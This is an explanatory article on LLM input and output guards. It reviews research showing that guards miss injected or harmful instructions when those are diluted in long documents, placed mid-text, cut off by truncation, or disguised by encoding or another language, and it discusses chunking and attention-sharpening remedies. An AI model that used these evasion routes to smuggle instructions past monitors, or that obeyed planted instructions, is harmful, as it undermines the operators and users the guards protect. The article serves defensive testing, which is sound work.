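# Long-context instruction smuggling and multilingual instruction override: how LLM guards miss instructions, and how to test for it

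## What do guard systems do, and what are these attacks?

A guard is a filter that checks the text going into or out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chat assistants and software agents, and allows, blocks or flags it. It runs separately from the main model, so an operator can update it without retraining that model. Operators use guards because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough on its own (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Guards miss instructions that are deep in a long input, encoded, or written in a language the guard handles poorly, though the main model often reads the same text without trouble.

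### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about its contracts and can search files and send email. A user types a question, and the input guard scores it. If the question passes, the application adds it to the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and sends the combined text to the main model. The model may answer immediately or request a tool call, such as a file search. If it requests a tool call, the application runs it, adds the result to the model's context (all the text the model works from) and lets the model continue. An agent repeats this loop many times. An output guard scores the final reply before it reaches the user.

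*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard for Russian and English whose "unsafe" verdict is only a signal. The surrounding application decides whether to block, refuse or rewrite. The paper also states a limit that many deployments share, which is that the guard cannot catch an instruction in a retrieved document if nobody sends it that document. In the contract example, the input guard checked the question, and the file went straight to the model. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post by the software company Red Hat, says an agent system would need checks between agents and their internal and external data stores, between agents and models, and between one agent and another. A simple chatbot has few of these connections.

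Output guards can also lack context, because some replies look harmless unless they are read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic addressed this by replacing separate input and output guards with an "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens (word fragments), as the model produces it. Red-teamers, whose job was to break the system, found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, though two failures are very few to calculate a rate from. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

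### How each type of guard reaches a verdict

The oldest type is the rule-based guard, which flags text that matches fixed patterns, such as keywords or regular expressions (formulas that describe sets of character strings), and lets the rest through. This method is fast, and an engineer can see exactly why the guard flagged something, but a rule covers only the wordings its author thought of. Red Hat compares guards in general to web application firewalls, which screen web traffic for known attacks and are, in its view, a safety net at best. The comparison fits rule-based guards most closely.

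Classifier guards learn from labelled examples instead. The small ones use an encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, and a final layer that turns those numbers into a score. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation describes a guard that labels text "benign" or "malicious" based on this score; a two-word greeting scores 0.001. The guard needs no written policy and gives no reasons. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the larger version has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, while a version with 22 million parameters takes about 19 milliseconds.

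A generative guard is a language model fine-tuned to write a verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later guards followed. The guard's input contains a list of harm categories with guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard's first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and if the verdict is unsafe, a second line lists the categories violated. Because the categories and guidelines are part of the input, an operator can change them without retraining the guard.

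The verdict comes from arithmetic on that first token. Before a language model emits a token it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, define the guard's margin as

m = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe),

where ℓ is the logit. If only those two answers compete, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 2 gives 88%, a margin of −2 gives 12%, and a margin of zero gives exactly 50%. HiveTraceGuard-Pro takes whichever logit is larger, which amounts to a fixed boundary at 50%. Anything that pushes the margin below zero turns a correct detection into a miss, even if the guard still registers some of the danger.

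An operator can also use a general model as the judge without fine-tuning it. Kramár and colleagues appended each input to a fixed detection prompt, sent it to one of Google's Gemini models and parsed the answer. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. A general judge has broad knowledge, including of many languages, but it is expensive. If it is as capable as the model it monitors, checking every interaction could double the bill.

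The cheapest learned guards are activation probes. As the main model processes a text it computes a vector of internal numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes those vectors as input, and since the main model has to compute them anyway, the only extra cost is the probe's own arithmetic. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations x_j by a learned weight vector w and averages over the n tokens:

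f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

It then adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. A related method, kNNGuard, needs no training. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, explains that it stores the activations of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the 13 nearest, with closer examples counting for more.

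Deployed systems often combine several types of guard in a cascade. A probe or small classifier scores every input. The system allows inputs that score below a low threshold, flags those above a high one, and sends the rest to a more compute-intensive model. In the Gemini work, passing 8% of inputs to a judge gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the judge alone, though with wide error bars. One of Anthropic's designs sent about 10% of traffic to a second stage. This kind of cascade saves compute, but its first stage must be sensitive enough to attacks, because the second stage never receives the inputs that the first one allows.

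### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model break its own safety rules. The two overlap, and authorities distinguish them differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack, separate from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker alters a web page, document or other outside source that the application later feeds to the model.

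In direct injection, the user tries to override the operator. In indirect injection, the user may be the victim. For example, the contract assistant's user asks an innocent question, the search results include a file containing a third party's instruction, and the model acts on it with the user's permissions. Agents are more exposed to this attack because every tool result is added to the model's context. NIST attributes the weakness to the fact that LLMs receive data and instructions through the same channel. Developers try to compensate by training models to give some sources priority over others, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy, but the text still arrives as one stream.

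The distinction matters to anyone buying a guard because products with that name detect different things. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. Llama Guard checks for harmful content in categories such as violence or criminal planning. A line in a tool result that tells an agent to forward a file to an outside address may fall under none of Llama Guard's categories. A plainly worded request for help with a crime contains no override, so it doesn't meet Prompt Guard 2's definition of malicious. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the tester used inputs the guard wasn't designed to detect.

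Indirect injection is also harder to label. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident. Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry for *Prompt Guard 86M* advised operators to apply that stricter filter to third-party content, where nobody expects prompt-like text and where an injection can target users. Meta dropped the label in version 2 because it found the objective too broad to be useful. The reasoning behind the old advice still holds, but operators who want to filter documents more strictly than user input now need another method, such as a lower threshold for documents.

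### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Two numbers describe a guard's performance at a given setting. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags. Oblakov and colleagues give the counts behind one of their tests, on Russian requests that they had deliberately obfuscated:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
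|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 2,402 | 354 | 2,756 |
| Safe requests | 475 | 3,124 | 3,599 |

The guard flagged 2,402 of 2,756 unsafe examples (87.2% recall) and missed the other 12.8%. It also wrongly flagged 475 of 3,599 safe examples, a false-positive rate of 13.2%. Most flags on this test set were correct, but attacks are rare in real traffic. If one request in a thousand were unsafe, the same rates would produce about 870 correct flags and 132,000 false alarms per million requests, too many for any support team to review.

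The decision threshold is the score at which a guard starts to flag. Lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so choosing a threshold is a policy decision about which mistake is worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds in one of their comparisons so that the system would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The card for Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a guard that screens retrieved documents, gives a threshold of 0.9808, tuned to keep false positives at or below 2% on development data.

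Some evaluations report AUROC (or AUC), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked unsafe item scores higher than a randomly picked safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Guards with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in how many attacks they catch at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard reached 0.987 and the second 0.998, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. Anyone comparing guards therefore needs recall at a false-positive rate they can accept, measured on text like their own. They should also check whether one threshold works for every language, since scores may not mean the same thing in each. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers say they did not calibrate the guard by language.

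### Texts longer than the guard can read at once

Every classifier guard has an inspection window, the stretch of text it scores in one pass. Prompt Guard 2's window is 512 tokens, much shorter than an ordinary contract.

The crudest way to handle a longer text is truncation, which keeps what fits and discards the rest. The guard then misses any attack in the discarded part, which is the end of the text if the software keeps the first 512 tokens and the beginning if it keeps the last 512. The card for the document-screening guard requires users to cut from the left, removing the beginning, to catch attacks at the end of a document, because the usual cut from the right would remove them.

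Ronchetti's audit shows that truncation can seem harmless when a guard is tested on the wrong benchmark. One branch of kNNGuard uses a text encoder that processes only the first 256 tokens. In a test of whether answers matched a source passage, the passage came first, so in every input above 1,000 tokens the encoder cut off both the question and the answer it was supposed to check. On a content-moderation benchmark, the same encoder did well with long prompts because the harmful topic ran throughout each prompt and the opening was enough to reveal it.

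Chunking avoids the blind area by splitting the text into pieces and scoring each one, as Meta recommends for longer inputs. A cut can still split an instruction between two pieces, a smaller weakness that overlapping windows address. The card for Hugging Face's *prompt guard 68m* specifies windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 768, so neighbouring windows share 256 tokens. A text of 3,000 tokens then needs four windows, and any instruction of up to 256 tokens lies whole in at least one of them. A longer instruction, or one whose parts are pages apart, may still not appear whole in any window.

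The guard also needs a rule for combining the window scores. The obvious rule is to flag the text if any window exceeds the threshold, but every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-positive rate per window and independent errors, a harmless text of 20 windows would trigger the guard about 18% of the time. Averaging all the windows can miss an attack, because many harmless pages dilute the high score of one malicious page. Ronchetti averages the two highest-scoring windows, a compromise between these rules.

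A guard with a large window can still miss an instruction because of dilution: the unsafe share of an input falls as harmless text surrounds it. Suppose the averaging probe gives each of an instruction's 50 tokens a score of 4 and every harmless token a score of −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, which is clearly suspicious. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it is −0.75, so the probe no longer flags the text, even though it has processed every token of the instruction. Generative guards do not compute a plain average, but Chen and colleagues found that these guards' margins also shrink as harmless text accumulates. Recall was roughly 50 percentage points lower at the longest inputs than at the shortest.

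### Three attack families and their common causes

Long-context instruction smuggling means placing an instruction in a long input so that the guard misses it but the model still reads it. An encoded payload is an instruction that must be decoded or normalised before it reads as plain text. The guard scores characters unlike anything it was trained to flag, but the model may still recover the meaning. Multilingual instruction override means using another language, or a mix of languages, to get an instruction past a guard or to make the model follow it over the operator's instructions.

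"Long-context instruction smuggling" and "multilingual instruction override" are descriptive labels with no standard definition, and the security field groups these attacks differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, has one scenario called "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack" and another for instructions split into parts. SC Media, a trade publication, groups encodings, split messages, emojis and foreign languages together as obfuscation. So when a vendor claims protection against "obfuscated attacks", a buyer has to ask which of these the vendor tested. An attack can also belong to more than one category. For example, Oblakov and colleagues describe Russian attacks that combine replaced instructions with transliteration, changing both the language and the written form.

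One cause the attack families share is that the guard reads less text than the model. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini on prompts of up to 1.04 million tokens, and a guard that reads 512 tokens at a time would need more than 2,000 windows to cover the longest. A guard can also miss text because of where it is placed, as when a tool result reaches the model without passing through the guard. An activation probe is less limited because it uses activations that the main model has computed for the whole text, but it can still lose the signal when it condenses them into one score.

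A guard may also recognise fewer languages and encodings than the model it protects. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 for attacks in eight languages, far fewer than a large general model can follow. The 22-million-parameter version starts from a base model with no multilingual pretraining, and its AUC on Meta's multilingual test is 0.942, compared with 0.995 for the larger version. A guard can receive the full text of an instruction in Thai or in an encoded form and still miss it because it hasn't learned to recognise such text as dangerous.

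The last cause is limited computation. A guard has to answer before the user notices a delay, so operators choose a faster and less capable model than the one it protects. Red Hat argues that this leaves a permanent opening, because the main model can decode disguised instructions that the guard cannot, and an equally capable guard would make every request slower and more expensive. That argument is sound in general, but size doesn't reliably predict how well a particular guard performs. In one comparison, the 0.6-billion-parameter HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections, while the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught 52.9%. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had an advantage because its developers assembled the test, and at least 27.1% of the items overlapped with its training data. Llama Guard 4 is also built for a different task, judging content against a fixed set of harm categories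 rather than detecting overrides. Even with a generous allowance for both points, a guard's training data seems to matter at least as much as its size.

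## How much do guards miss when the input is long?

Developers mostly test guards on short texts. Chen and colleagues found that unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points as inputs grew from 256 words to 32,768, while average performance on safe text barely changed. Their study concerns harmful content. There is less evidence on injected instructions in long documents, and it is harder to interpret.

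### A short sample in a long text

The benchmark uses a "needle in a haystack" design. The needle is a short text with a known label, safe or unsafe, and the haystack is the harmless text around it. A guard is correct if its verdict on the whole input matches the needle's label.

Chen and colleagues took their needles, a mix of user prompts and model replies, from 17 public benchmarks for guards. For the haystack, they sampled 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut them into chunks of up to 2,048 characters, and discarded any chunk that at least one guard in a group flagged. They built inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, and placed the needle at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. Each needle appeared twice, once in random filler and once in filler on a similar topic. The full set has 30,400 inputs, with 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe at each length.

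Very long inputs severely dilute an unsafe needle. A 64-word needle makes up 25% of a 256-word input, 6.3% of 1,024 words, 1.6% of 4,096 words and 0.2% of 32,768 words. The correct verdict is the same at every length because the needle doesn't change.

The filtering makes the labels reliable, but it also leaves the haystack with fewer passages that set off false alarms than real documents have. If a document contains an attack, a false alarm on some other passage still counts as a detection. Recall on ordinary files could therefore be somewhat higher than in this test, even if the guard recognizes no more of the attacks.

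### Results for individual guards

The table shows unsafe recall, in per cent, for seven of the guards. The last column gives safe recall (the share of safe inputs that the guard allowed) at the shortest and longest lengths.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73 | 81.59 | 81.27 | 78.59 | 68.91 | 81.12 → 79.94 |
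| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86 | 89.23 | 86.95 | 74.41 | 50.32 | 67.19 → 77.81 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86 | 84.55 | 79.95 | 62.82 | 33.45 | 84.75 → 95.25 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.41 | 47.27 | 17.09 | 21.68 | 25.09 | 92.12 → 85.00 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.14 | 37.73 | 25.86 | 15.68 | 14.50 | 92.12 → 98.25 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45 | 21.55 | 6.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.75 → 100.00 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36 | 76.32 | 13.73 | 2.27 | 0.09 | 83.75 → 56.94 |

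On 256-word inputs, WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on both measures. At 32,768 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 68.91% of unsafe inputs, while WildGuard caught two out of 2,200. Model size doesn't explain the ranking in general. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest model in the study, but the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard4 caught only 7.27% at the longest length, while the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard caught 50.32%. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe inputs at every length, which is a high rate for most applications.

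Part of WildGuard's failure comes from badly formatted outputs. At the longest length, 39.71% did not follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable output as an error. An application that blocked every input whose verdict it could not read would stop some of the attacks WildGuard missed, but it would also block a large share of harmless documents.

Stable safe recall is weak evidence that guards handle long inputs well. Across all the rows of the paper's results, safe recall rose by an average of 1.3 points (the paper's text gives -1.3, but the rows average to a gain). Four guards got worse on safe text, largely because of unreadable outputs. The other rows all improved because those guards became more likely to call any long input safe. At 16,384 words, for example, ShieldGemma flagged nothing, which gave it perfect safe recall and zero unsafe recall.

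Chen and colleagues describe 15 guards, but these are 13 distinct models, because both Qwen3Guard models are listed twice, in strict and loose mode. Strict mode counts a "controversial" verdict as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. They also call the decline in recall monotonic, meaning that recall never rises with length, which is true of the average but not of every guard. NemotronGuardV2's recall recovered from 17.09% at 4,096 words to 25.09% at 32,768, and recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose slightly at the last step in length.

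Average unsafe recall across the 13 models, with the Qwen models in strict mode, fell from 76% at 256 words to 64% at 1,024, 45% at 4,096 and 25% at 32,768. About three-fifths of that drop had happened by 4,096 words, the length of an ordinary contract or a long email thread.

### Dilution and length as separate causes

Adding filler makes an input longer and also shrinks its unsafe share, so the main benchmark cannot show which change makes guards miss more. Chen and colleagues built a control set of 8,800 inputs that reach the same lengths but consist entirely of copies of the unsafe needle.

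| Average unsafe recall, 13 models | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in harmless filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 points |
| Needle repeated to fill the input | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 points |

Recall fell about a third as much when the needles were repeated, so most of the loss seems to come from dilution and a smaller part from length itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that length has this effect because of limits on how much text a guard can process and how well it handles positions beyond those in its training.

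Subtracting one row from the other gives only a rough split. Filling 32,768 words with a 64-word request takes 512 copies, and each copy gives the guard another chance to detect the request. The 18-point fall may therefore understate the effect of length on a natural document.

The study also groups inputs by the unsafe share of their words. When unsafe text made up at least half of the input, guards caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. These results fit the dilution account, but they can't separate the effect of dilution from that of length, because the inputs with the smallest unsafe shares are also among the longest.

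Dilution explains one result less well. Chen and colleagues ran six of the guards on a set of long jailbreak prompts in which the text around the request is also harmful. Adding harmful text should not lower the share of the prompt that is unsafe, yet mean recall fell from 93.3% on prompts of about 4,000 words to 39.4% on the longest group. One of the six guards returned unreadable output on 88.1% of these prompts. But a single guard can lower a six-guard average by at most 17 points, so recall must also have fallen among the other five. Either length or the unusual format of the prompts must have contributed.

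Length can also disable a guard that compares an input's activations with those of stored examples. Ronchetti found that one branch of kNNGuard fell to an AUROC between 0.513 and 0.598, little better than chance, when its stored examples had at most 256 tokens and the inputs had more than 1,000. The activations at the last token shift systematically as a text grows, because the model combines information from more tokens. A long input therefore differs from all the short examples, safe and unsafe, and its nearest neighbours are a poor indication of whether it is dangerous. This failure could occur even on a document that is entirely harmful.

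### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined six guards internally to find out how harmless filler changes the verdict. A language model uses earlier text through attention heads, components that assign a weight to each token they can read. If token j has a raw score s_j, its weight is

a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k),

where the sum runs over all the tokens available to the head. The weights add up to 1. Each extra token adds a term to the denominator, so the weight on an unsafe passage falls even when the passage's own scores stay the same.

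Suppose a 64-token passage is so relevant that e^s is 100 times larger for each of its tokens than for a filler token. In an input of 256 tokens, the passage receives 6,400 / 6,592, or 97%, of the attention. In an input of 32,768 tokens, it receives 6,400 / 39,104, or 16%. The passage's share of the text is 128 times smaller in the longer input, and its share of the attention is about six times smaller.

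Measured attention followed a similar pattern. At the last token before the verdict, attention to the unsafe needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs, depending on the guard. The needle still received much more attention for its length than the filler did, but not enough to offset the amount of filler. In the control inputs made of repeated needles, attention to unsafe text rose with length.

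The margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits shrank along with attention in all six guards, and in several it dropped below zero for many inputs. The margin did not fall systematically on the repeated-needle inputs.

The top 5% of attention heads accounted for between 28.3% and 52.4% of all attention to the needle, depending on the guard. The heads that most consistently attended more to the needle than to the filler were mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. The general-purpose models behind these guards already use largely the same heads. Guard training strengthened those heads' focus on unsafe text but didn't create a new mechanism for finding it.

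Chen and colleagues tested whether attention, margin and recall move together by calculating partial correlations over 48 data points, from six guards at eight lengths each. A partial correlation measures the association between two quantities after removing what a third explains, here the logarithm of length. The partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

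These correlations modestly support the proposed chain. Margin and recall are almost bound to correlate because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The 48 points also come from only six guards, so some of the association may reflect lasting differences between those guards. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the chain, not as proof of cause.

Two interventions at lengths of 8,192 words and above go further. In the first, the researchers hid parts of the input from the guard:

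| Text visible to the guard | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Full input | 47.8% |
| Unsafe needle only | 70.2% |
| Same amount of filler, needle hidden | 24.0% |

The guards therefore had a much higher detection rate when they could see only the needle. But hiding the filler both removes dilution and shortens the visible text, and the filler-only condition can't separate these effects because the guards can't see the needle. In that condition, they still flagged 24.0% of inputs, so some of the detections counted in the recall figures for long inputs may be false alarms or reactions to other visible text.

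The second intervention is better evidence of cause because it left the input unchanged. The researchers multiplied the attention that selected heads gave to the unsafe needle. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention to the needle must therefore affect the verdict. But hiding the filler recovered 22 points, so weakened attention in these heads explains only part of the loss.

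### Position and surrounding text

The position of unsafe text can greatly change the detection rate, even when the input's length and unsafe share stay the same. Chen and colleagues found higher recall for unsafe text at the start or end than at the three middle positions, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". For user prompts, the gap was 6.67 points at 256 words and 30.88 points at 16,384 words. For model replies, it grew from 0.10 to 17.92 points.

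Guards don't detect attacks equally well at the start and end of a text. In replies, they did best at every length when the unsafe text came first. In prompts, recall for needles at the very end fell from 55.49% at 16,384 words to 31.27% at 32,768, so the advantage of that position largely disappeared. Guards also differed widely. NemotronReasoning-4B's recall was 44 points higher at the ends than in the middle, averaged over inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words, whereas GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed well across positions. WildGuard and ShieldGemma had recall close to zero at every position.

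A tester who always puts the attack at the end of a document will therefore overestimate many guards. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain because the sample counts imply that each needle appears at only one position, so scores at different positions come from different needles. Differences between needles are unlikely to explain gaps of 30 or 40 points.

The subject of the filler has a smaller effect. Average recall was 1.73 to 4.45 points higher when the filler was on a topic related to the harmful passage than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risky subject.

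They also checked whether the main result depends on Wikipedia. They placed 800 needles in real chatbot conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia text, and ran the same six guards:

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 27.3% | −41.3 |
| Source code | 83.7% | 49.0% | −34.7 |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 38.7% | −33.0 |

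Recall fell substantially in all three. The same six guards lost about 50 points on English Wikipedia filler, so the size of the loss depends on the surrounding text. These figures are less precise than the main benchmark's because they appear to rest on about 50 unsafe inputs per length for each type of filler.

A separate experiment suggests that the unsafe share doesn't fully describe the problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) surrounded harmlessly worded injected instructions with either a coherent, ordinary document or neutral padding of the same length. At 600 characters, a ProtectAI detector gave the instructions an average attack score of 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding.

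The unsafe share was the same in both cases, so something about ordinary prose lowered the score. The test used only about 100 words of surrounding text, and the effect may be particular to one detector, since the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in every condition. But every type of filler in the LongGuard benchmark was natural, coherent text, so the losses there may come from both a shrinking unsafe share and the effect of ordinary prose.

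### Injected instructions in long documents

The LongGuard needles come mostly from tests of harmful content, and Chen and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic inputs as a limitation. A guard that finds a violent passage in 10,000 words may still miss an injected instruction that has no harmful wording. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a more natural test, assembled from long conversations, incident summaries and operational reports with unsafe material in different places, but the developers were testing their own guard.

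*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine injection detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The detectors had to find instructions planted in academic papers, résumés, email threads and code changes. Each task used 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones. The table gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of clean documents wrongly flagged, for five of the detectors on the synthetic sets.

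| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 62% / 4% | 42% / 0% | 98% / 1% | 37% / 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% / 75% | 0% / 41% | 0% / 95% | 5% / 73% |
| PIShield | 34% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 13% / 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 3% / 43% | 0% / 35% | 21% / 43% | 19% / 23% |
| DataSentinel | 0% / 100% | 0% / 99% | 14% / 77% | 0% / 54% |

The other four guards were useless at their settings, since two missed every attack and two flagged every document. PIShield came closest to a workable result on code changes, missing 13% of attacks with no false alarms, but it missed 85% of attacks on emails. Results on the real documents were much the same. Prompt Guard missed every attack in the email set, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged every clean email.

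These independent measurements on realistic documents give a buyer good reason to distrust a detector's scores on short prompts. They do not show how much of the failure comes from length, because Liu and colleagues did not run the nine detectors on short versions of the same documents. Their main attack, which imitated an official source, might have evaded some of the detectors even in a single paragraph.

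In the paper-review task, a defence that combines detection with removal became less effective as the input grew. DataSentinel first flags a document, PromptLocate then finds the planted instruction, and the system deletes it before the main model reads the rest. Attacks got through 13% of the time when the input was only the abstract, 19% with two further sections, and 45% with the full paper. Without any defence, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time at every length, so the increase is mostly due to the defence.

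The second step, finding one planted instruction among dozens of ordinary pages, is harder than detection and is probably the weak point. In the main paper-review test, DataSentinel flagged every paper, clean or attacked, which leaves little room for detection to get worse. Liu and colleagues say their experiment shows that adding harmless text has an effect, but cannot separate the effect of dilution from that of position.

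Biswas compares detector scores for instructions on their own and inside a document, though with much shorter texts. The ProtectAI detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 in a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 scored them at 0.001 and 0.005, so it did not recognise them in either form. Instructions with harmful wording scored lower in a document on all three detectors tested, falling from 0.105 to 0.072 on the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 0.056 to 0.012 on the smaller one.

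Biswas gave each detector a fixed threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless short prompts. When documents contained instructions that changed the model's behaviour without harmful wording, the ProtectAI detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. The three detectors also missed 55%, 53% and 84%, respectively, of direct attacks in short prompts, so only part of the failure comes from moving the instructions into documents. Biswas also cut inputs at 512 tokens and placed the instructions at the end, so the detector may never have received the instruction if the document was longer than that.

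Prompt Guard 2 thus flagged most clean documents in one study and missed most behaviour-changing instructions in the other. The studies used different documents, attacks and settings, and either result alone would be misleading about how the guard behaves on other files.

A fixed threshold can also make a guard look less capable than it is. Biswas tested a general language model as a judge, and it missed 80.5% of the behaviour-changing instructions at the threshold chosen on short prompts. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.909, so it usually scored an attacked document above a clean one, but its scores had shifted while the threshold stayed the same. The LongGuard results do not show whether this also happened to the guards tested there, since they report recall at each guard's normal decision boundary and not how well the guards rank long inputs.

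### Guards that score each passage separately

Dilution depends on how a guard combines its evidence. Kramár and colleagues found that MultiMax, their new family of activation probes, generalised better to long prompts than probes that take a plain average.

Averaging can still be the better choice when the evidence is spread out. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to combine token scores when looking for conversations that could lead to serious harm. A plain average and two weighted averages did best overall, because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Taking the maximum biased the probe towards the most alarming token. The paper did not test the effect of length, but the comparison explains why no one rule suits both evidence spread across a conversation and a single planted sentence.

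Taking the maximum score has a clear advantage for planted instructions because harmless text elsewhere on the page cannot lower it. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the whole page. The instruction's position on the page makes almost no difference to detection. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms low, the detector reached an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 98.19 on raw web-page code and about 90 on two simplified versions of the pages. It wrongly flagged 0.83% to 1.24% of clean pages.

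Its developers trained and tested it on data from the same benchmark, so it could do considerably worse on unfamiliar attacks. Still, the result shows that a small detector can find injected instructions in full web pages, and that dilution causes heavy losses only in particular designs.

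## What restores detection in long inputs, and at what cost?

A guard that misses a short unsafe passage in a long text often detects the same passage when given it alone. Most remedies therefore give the passage more weight, either by splitting the text into smaller pieces or by changing how the guard combines evidence from the whole text. Chen and colleagues tried both approaches on six open-weight guards without retraining them. Detection improved a good deal on long inputs, but splitting the text also made the guards flag many more harmless ones.

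### Chunked detection

Chunked detection splits an input into non-overlapping pieces of a fixed number of words, scores each piece separately, and flags the whole input if the guard classifies any piece as unsafe. An unsafe passage that isn't split between pieces then makes up a much larger share of the text the guard scores at once.

When the six guards read each input whole, their mean F1 score on the LongGuard benchmark fell from 82.71 at 256 words to 40.21 at 32,768. When the inputs were split into 256-word chunks, it fell only from 81.70 to 78.10. On the shortest inputs, all four chunk sizes that Chen and colleagues tried scored slightly lower than no chunking, so there is little reason to chunk short text.

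### Attention-head sharpening

Sharpening leaves the text whole and changes the guard's attention instead. In an attention head, a token's weight depends on its raw score s_j = (q · k_j) / √d, where q is a vector for the token doing the reading, k_j is a vector for the token being read, and d is the length of those vectors. Sharpening divides every score by a temperature τ between 0 and 1:

a_j = e^(s_j/τ) / Σ e^(s_k/τ)

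With τ = 1, this is ordinary attention. A smaller τ widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens get a larger share of the attention. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each token of a 64-token unsafe passage has 100 times the weight of a filler token. In an input of 32,768 tokens, the passage gets 16% of the head's attention. Setting τ to 0.5 squares the weight ratio from 100 to 10,000, and the passage's share rises to 640,000 / 672,704, or about 95%.

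Sharpening helps only if the head already favours the unsafe passage, because it amplifies whatever scores highest. Chen and colleagues therefore sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that had most consistently favoured unsafe passages over filler. Too much sharpening can worsen detection. For example, a temperature of 0.1 on 10% of heads lowered F1 on 256-word inputs from 82.71 to 79.04.

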